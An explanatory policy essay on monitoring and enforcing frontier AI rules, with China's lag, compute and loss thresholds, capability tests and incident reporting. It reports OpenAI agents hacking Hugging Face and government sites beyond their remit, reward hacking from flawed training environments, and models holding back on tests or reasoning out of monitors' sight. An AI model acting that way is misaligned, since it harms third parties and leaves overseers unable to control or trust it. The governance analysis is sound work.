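# Monitoring and enforcing AI development rules when foreign rivals are close to the frontier

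## How close China is and what a regulator has to do

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments that want to regulate them worry mainly about dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm through biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or AI research that runs without human direction. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most frontier models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI build near-frontier models, which trail the frontier by months.

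This is a problem for any government that wants to limit dangerous development at home, because its law binds only the developers within its reach. A foreign developer can still reach the same capability some months later and perhaps give it away. This has already happened with hacking skill. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and let anyone download it in November. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks. If Washington had banned Mythos 5 outright, the ban would have kept that level of skill out of general circulation for perhaps five months, or somewhat longer if Moonshot was learning from American models.

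### Training, chips and data centres

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text (a "token") trillions of times, and the training process adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Much of the post-training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a checker grades the attempts, and the training process reinforces the behavior that led to the good ones.

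All of this consumes arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a common approximation for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for any given token. Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula then implies about 36 trillion training tokens.

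Developers do this work on specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, Qwen3 needed about 140,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips for ten weeks. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels this estimate speculative. That much computation would take 100,000 chips nearly five months. So many chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and they need a purpose-built data centre. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US House committee that American data centres are now reaching gigawatt scale. Large training runs are therefore hard to hide, which is why so many enforcement proposals start from compute.

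Compute is a loose guide to capability, though. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 four months later, on less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. Capability can also rise without a new pretraining run. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's July model, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning. An inspector looking only for new pretraining runs would have missed K3.1 Pro.

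### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP without a licence, and a company owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

Monitoring means gathering information on what developers are doing, with or without their consent. The regulator collects electricity records and learns that the site drew nearly full power for two months. In that time the chips could have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the limit. So an illegal run was possible, but the records do not prove one. The company replies that it was using the chips to answer customers' questions, which also takes power.

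Verification means checking the company's reply without relying on the company's word. The regulator might pick pieces of the logged work, rerun them on machines it trusts, and see whether the results match. If they don't, or if the logged work accounts for only half of the electricity used, the reply has failed the check.

Enforcement is what the government does to prevent, stop or punish a breach of the rules. It can order a company to halt a training run or delete a model, fine the company, or prosecute its managers.

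If the same building were in China, monitoring would still work in part, since satellites could photograph the site and intelligence agencies might learn more. Verification would mostly stop, because an American regulator could not demand the logs. Enforcement by court order would be impossible, leaving only pressure or a bargain. There are also more developers to track in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

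### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The same method works on a later set of Epoch's scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. This estimate is very uncertain, because Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, OpenAI's GPT-5 had matched it eight months earlier, and if it is at the top, no American model then on public sale had matched it.

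The US government got a similar answer by a different route. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

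CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

Other measures make the gap look small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported a gap of 2.7 percentage points on a public leaderboard, down from between 17 and 31 points in 2023. These figures come from a weak secondary source, *The Microeconomic Edge*, an article on the website of the hotel company Lavender Hotels. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*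 (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

The percentage gap between two models' test scores depends heavily on the test, and it doesn't measure how far behind one model is in time. GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 scored 96% on one mathematics contest, which has become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. Developers can also train towards public tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked level with American models about two months old.

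CAISI's method has its own problems. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI has not yet published a full description of PortBench, so outsiders cannot check it, and it estimated V4's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. The weighting matters more. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, so three of the nine tests V4 took (PortBench, one cybersecurity test and one abstract reasoning test) carry about half the total weight. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by at least 33 points on each of those three. It was within seven points on the other six, including a mathematics contest on which the two models tied.

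In CAISI's defence, it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. British testers also found V4 behind, though by less on some tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap at five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven months on long ones. The eight-month figure looks sound as a measure that gives a lot of weight to hacking and unfamiliar problems. That weighting makes sense for a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities, but not for a company choosing a cheap model for its help desk.

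### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The July release of Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of web-page coding. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up and that the old estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held.

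The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Chinese models lag American ones by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's. Kimi K3 was strongest on tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. It was much weaker at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit a browser component, while the best American models succeeded 20 times on average.

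All of these figures measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A government that has just forbidden something needs the forward gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The two measures agree while progress is steady but differ when the leader has just made a sudden advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was such an advance. Scaling01 projected in July that Chinese models would match its overall score in March 2027, a forward gap of 11 months, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months.

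Unreleased models make the gap even harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before it was announced, and a comparison of public models misses that head start. Chinese developers presumably hold models back too, so such a comparison could overstate the gap as well as understate it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In the same week, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that a small DeepSeek model had come second on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the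 Artificial Analysis index, most likely because American companies had released new models in between. It also reported that K3.1 Pro had taken only 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model.

Estimates of China's lag made in the last weeks of 2026 range from about three months to nine, which Ahmed (2026) gave as a possible upper figure in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 puts the gap between releases at about four months. For dangerous capabilities, four to eight months seems a fair working range, and planning on a single number would be a mistake.

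It is unclear whether the lag will shrink. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies meant to spend in 2026 alone. Chinese developers make up some of the difference with more efficient designs and some with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Chan thinks distillation is real but helps only up to a point and cannot explain all of the Chinese progress.

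### Why open weights matter

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run them. The benefits include privacy, low cost and safety research that needs access to a model's internals. But open weights limit what a regulator can do. A government can order the developer of a closed model to monitor how customers use it, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Once weights are released, users can remove the safeguards and copy the files, and no order to a company can recall those copies.

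Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's index. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its tests of K3.1 Pro suggest that this lag has broadly held. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards.

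The time for stopping a particular release is far shorter. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left outsiders 12 days to test the model before its release became irreversible. Running the model afterwards takes much less hardware than training it. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. A small company can rent that many, and a regulator looking for clusters of 100,000 chips will not notice them.

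That leaves whatever restraint the developer builds in. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers asked again until it complied. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro and deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI still found it as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks, so either the reduction was small or it missed the skills those attacks need.

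## Writing a rule whose breach can be seen

Governments want to forbid dangerous capabilities, but nobody can observe a capability in a model that doesn't exist yet. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers build models above a set level of capability. A law can target that level directly, through tests of finished models, or it can limit something that comes earlier and roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

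The main quantities a rule could use, in the order an inspector could first measure them, are the size of a computing cluster, training compute, pretraining loss, scores on capability tests, and the share of a developer's AI research done by AI.

### Cluster size

A cluster is a set of chips connected closely enough to train one model together. A rule can limit the number of chips or their combined speed in FLOP per second. Large clusters take many months to build, so the authorities get long notice, and the owner, the chip seller, the electricity company and any state with satellites can observe the work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10 megawatts. A cluster of that size has roughly the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips. Cluster size is the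 only one of the five quantities that a foreign government can observe before the model exists and without the developer's help.

A modest cluster can still complete a large training run if it runs for long enough. Running at 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10,000 of them perform 3.5 × 10^23. They would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in under ten months. A developer could also spread its chips over several buildings and train across the network, though training would be somewhat slower. Or it could try consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

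A ban on large clusters would also be very crude, because it would stop companies from serving customers as well as from training models. It makes more sense to require that large clusters be registered and inspected than to ban them.

### Training compute

A developer has to book chips before a run starts, so it knows in advance how much compute the run will take. A cloud company that rents out the chips can count the hours but can't easily tell what the customer did with them. Everyone else has to estimate, and the estimates can be poor. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some far less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong,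 had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he says he now thinks some of those models fell below 10^26, but that "most" still allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

So a well-informed outsider was probably wrong by a factor of three about an American company. A regulator would have to rely on the same kind of guess for any foreign developer that keeps its parameter and token counts secret.

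The disclosure also matters for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes. McCandlish said that this threshold alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

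Drafts of international agreements differ by much more than that. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, some of which set a compute threshold. The strict limits range from 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10^25 in the draft by Al Ramiah and colleagues, to 10^27 in the drafts by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

| Strict limit on one model | Draft | H100s that would reach it in a year | What it would permit today |
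|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | about 80 | Small models, such as one with 10 billion active parameters and 16 trillion training tokens. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 is nearly five times over. |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | about 800 | Qwen3, at half the limit. Grok 4 is about 50 times over. |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | about 80,000 | Grok 4, at half the limit, and probably every model now on sale. |

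The strictest draft would forbid new training runs as large as one that a Chinese company completed in 2025. The two loosest would probably not have stopped any run so far, but they might soon, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

As the third column shows, a limit of 10^27 is hard to break within a year without a cluster that satellites can find, but 80 chips, which would fit in a small room, could break a limit of 10^24.

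### How a threshold erodes

Any fixed compute limit weakens with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the efficiency of training improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that costs C₀ today will cost, after *t* years,

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimated *g* at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. About 220 H100s could perform that last amount of computation in a year.

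Turning the formula round gives the time until a capability slips under a limit T:

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln g

For a capability that requires 10^26 today, a limit of 10^25 lasts 15 months and a limit of 10^24 lasts 31 months. These results depend heavily on *g*. The 10^25 limit lasts just over two years if efficiency triples each year, and one year if it improves tenfold each year.

A compute limit that would have stopped the leading developer might not stop a rival four to eight months behind. At sixfold yearly progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 over that lag. A rival that has learned the newer methods therefore needs only about a third to a half of the compute the leader used.

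A government can respond by lowering the limit every year, but it then has to look for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the threshold falls, while chip tracking and the monitoring of declared sites keep working at a rising cost.

It is unclear how close that point is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated McCandlish's disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. The forum user backslashN took the news as very bad for any treaty that relies on checking compute. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capability takes. If Fable 5 took 3 ×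 10^26 and Anthropic's later methods cut that threefold, matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. That seems right for now, but with sixfold progress a year, a 10^25 limit would keep Fable 5 out of reach for only about 15 months.

Developers can also game the count. A rule that covers only pretraining misses reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress, and the extra computation a model can use to reason about each question once it is in use. Caputo (2025) warned about this shift early on in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. A developer might continue training an old model and report only the new operations, or distil a second model from a large one and report only the second. Even "operation" needs a definition, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nesov puts the difference at 4.4 times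 on Nvidia's latest design. A careful rule would count every stage of training, include the models from which the new one was derived, and specify the numerical precision. Even then, as Kaplan cautions, the total for one run would leave out much of the compute that produced the model, because developers also use a great deal on experiments and on generating training data.

### Pretraining loss

If efficiency undermines compute limits, one remedy is to measure what the compute achieves, as pretraining loss does. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure. OpenAI published its own figures alongside the proposal, which AI developers almost never do.

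For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so the two measures carry the same information. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732. On this formula, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%.

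Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and then the next limit would apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects further field-changing abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. He bases his case for urgency on OpenAI's experience with mathematics, where solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another soon after staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

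The timing is good for a regulator because a developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning turns the raw model into a capable agent. But outsiders can't measure it without the raw model, which most companies never publish.

Predicting when a given limit would start to bind is harder. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing group METR, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would need almost three years to get from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Anyone who had set a limit in January from the past trend would have badly misjudged when it would bind. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly a measurement artefact,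 and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures, and gave three reasons against using loss as the limit. The first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the following figures, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern.

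| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can only be compared within a company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, during that period, so a regulator relying on a loss limit would have seen almost none of the progress.

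Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on loss. Kaplan's second objection, that developers can make the loss worse without making the final product worse, is more awkward for a lawmaker. They can change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs the developer almost nothing.

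A developer can also raise a model's measured loss by dividing text into longer tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000, its loss per token is 1.0 when the passage is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.25 when it is divided into 800, though the model predicts the passage equally well. A regulator can block this trick by measuring loss per character, but others are harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice that, but subtler versions surely exist, and it may be unclear whether a new training objective is a trick or a real improvement. They conclude that a loss limit needs technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the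 model briefly to bring out hidden ability.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compared four models that went through post-training together. Models with larger base models had lower, and therefore better, scores on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

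This evidence is thin for so large a claim. Kaplan calls it preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be under test. The comparison also varies the size of the base model, whereas the worry is about the amount of reinforcement learning. Kaplan acknowledges an opposing risk that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He expects monitoring models to improve as well, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

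Larsen and colleagues also warn that a company under a loss limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them. This matters for foreign rivals because a thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could use the accumulated methods to catch up very quickly. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit as one part of a larger scheme, because they expect the delay to be worthwhile and gross cheating to be noticeable. That seems reasonable for a voluntary standard among a few companies, but if breaching a loss limit were a criminal offence, the breach would be very hard to prove.

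### Tested capability and AI's share of research

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. Anyone with access to the finished model can run them. For domestic models, the developer or the law determines who has access, while testing a foreign model usually means waiting until it is on sale. Kaplan argues that capability tests are harder to game than loss. A developer that wants a low score on a broad index must either sell a worse product or deliberately hide the model's abilities, which an auditor has a fair chance of discovering.

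That argument works better for general ability than for the skills regulators worry about most. A company could hide its model's skill at making pathogens without losing many customers.

Tests also become outdated as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Their group, METR, tracks the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need. Cornelißen reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best agents could be handling tasks nearly 80% longer by the next quarterly test. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide, while only seven points separate Anthropic's best released model from its best unreleased one on the company's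 own index. A legal limit set anywhere in that range would lead to disputes about whether a model had crossed it.

The share of AI research done by AI is a different kind of measure because it depends on how a developer uses a model. The fear is that models will speed up the creation of their successors until people can no longer follow. Only the developer can observe this share, from its records of what its agents did, and only once the model is in use. Kaplan proposes tracking how much AI speeds up research and how often a person remains involved.

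Turning that share into a limit would be difficult because it depends on what one counts. If a team's agents write 95% of the code and run every experiment while a person chooses which ideas to try, AI's share is 95% of the programming but none of the main decisions. If the law counted human approvals, the company could comply by telling its staff to click "approve" all day.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a simpler rule, under which a developer would wait a set number of days after a new model finishes training before using it for AI research. An inspector could check the access logs to see whether the developer had waited. A developer could still cheat by using a nearly finished version of the model or by labelling research as product work, so the rule would have to cover both.

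### An early trigger or a late one

A lawmaker therefore has to choose between acting early on poor information and acting late on better information. Limits on clusters and compute apply before the model exists, but they catch harmless projects and miss efficient ones. Tests are more accurate, but they require a trained model, and by then someone can steal the weights and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November. The last scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for the best model it sells, and the company uses it internally. A test at release would come too late for such use.

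False alarms are damaging when a rival is close. Anthropic recently postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If a regulator imposed the same delay on a run that turned out to be harmless, and Chinese developers carried on, the delay would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of four to eight months. But if the regulator missed a dangerous run, the resulting model could go into use with no safeguards.

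The obvious compromise is to use the early measures to choose whom to inspect and the late ones to choose what to forbid. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s, which would take about six months. Under a combined rule, it would already have registered the cluster, and it would announce the run in advance because the total exceeds 10^25. When pretraining ended, it would report the model's loss on text that the regulator had kept secret. If the loss had fallen unusually far, inspectors would come in before reinforcement learning began. They would test the finished model before staff could use it for AI research, and the regulator would impose a ban only if the model failed. The regulator would revise the compute threshold every year as efficiency improved.

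Kaplan's own proposal is close to this. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The results would be checked by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict the build-up of unused training methods.

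Most of these steps depend on access to the developer. If the company with 5,000 chips were in China and had agreed to nothing, an American regulator would have no notice of the run, no loss figure and no say over internal use. The cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably, so the regulator's first good evidence might come from testing the model after release.

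## Detecting a dangerous capability inside a domestic company

An American company with the same 5,000 chips would have much less privacy. A domestic regulator with the right powers could demand its records, question its staff and test its models before release. Suppose the company begins pretraining on 1 January, finishes in late June, spends July on reinforcement learning, lets its staff use the model from 1 August and releases it in mid-September.

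### From plan to release

Before a training run, the company can file a plan that lists the chips, the parameters, the training tokens and any older model it will build on. The regulator can check that these numbers are consistent. For instance, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should keep 5,000 H100s busy for about 174 days. If the site draws full power for 300 days, the company has also done something else. But nobody can tell from the plan what the finished model will be able to do.

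Once training starts, the company records the loss as it goes. Loss tends to fall with compute along a curve of roughly this form:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

C is the compute used so far, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller runs, so they can forecast the final loss before the full run starts. If the loss in March is well below the forecast, either the company has found a better method or the test text has leaked into the training data, and an inspector should ask which. The curve does not predict particular skills, such as writing exploits, which may appear only during reinforcement learning.

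For those, the inspector needs to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers regularly save during training. The inspector could take the checkpoint from late March, give it some quick post-training and run the tests. If it passed, that would be a clear warning three months before pretraining ended. A failure would be less informative, because developers usually make each adjustment smaller towards the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably, and because quick post-training brings out only part of what a model can do.

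From 1 August the best evidence is in the company's own logs of which staff use the model, what they use it for, and how much compute they use. California's SB 53 gives the state a little of this information by requiring large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In this example the company could be selling the model before the state receives the first summary that covers it.

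By mid-September anyone can test the model. Checking it only then assumes that customers are the first people who could do harm with it. This is roughly true for help with biological weapons, since few employees of an AI company want to make one, but false for AI research, where the company is the main user. If the model doubles the speed of the company's research, the company will make as much progress in the six weeks before release as it used to make in 12, and the next model may be well under way before anyone has checked this one.

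Proposals for American law still tend to focus on release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a draft federal framework built around a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Under the draft, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the check would depend on CAISI's staffing.

Earlier checks would slow down ordinary work, because developers train many experimental models, nearly all of them harmless, and each would need an inspection before staff could use it. A regulator could limit the delay by inspecting only models whose loss or early test scores were much better than those of any model the company already used.

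### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

Accidents also reveal what a model can do, and a regulator can require companies to report them, but a company can report only what it has noticed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI got in touch the same day, unaware that the agents were its own. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI learned this on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about an internal investigation and found that both companies were looking into the same event.

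Hugging Face noticed the hack before OpenAI did. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The public learned only in September, from Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), that the agents had been active against Hugging Face since May.

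Other cases surfaced a week later, again partly through outsiders. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health-statistics site on 18 June (Ortutay 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The next day Transluce, an independent research lab, disclosed that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department site.

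California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the state is right, the legal power to demand documents does not guarantee a quick or complete answer.

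The rules also have to make clear what counts as an incident. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable attack. An AI law could leave it similarly unclear whether to count an agent that reads a public government website in an unexpected way.

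### What a capability test can prove

A model's success on a test is much stronger evidence than its failure. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into similar networks. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have handled it badly or the model may have held back.

Kimi K3's 41 straight failures in the browser test that AISI and CAISI gave it are a good example. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, the highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* straight failures, at the usual 95% level, comes from

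(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

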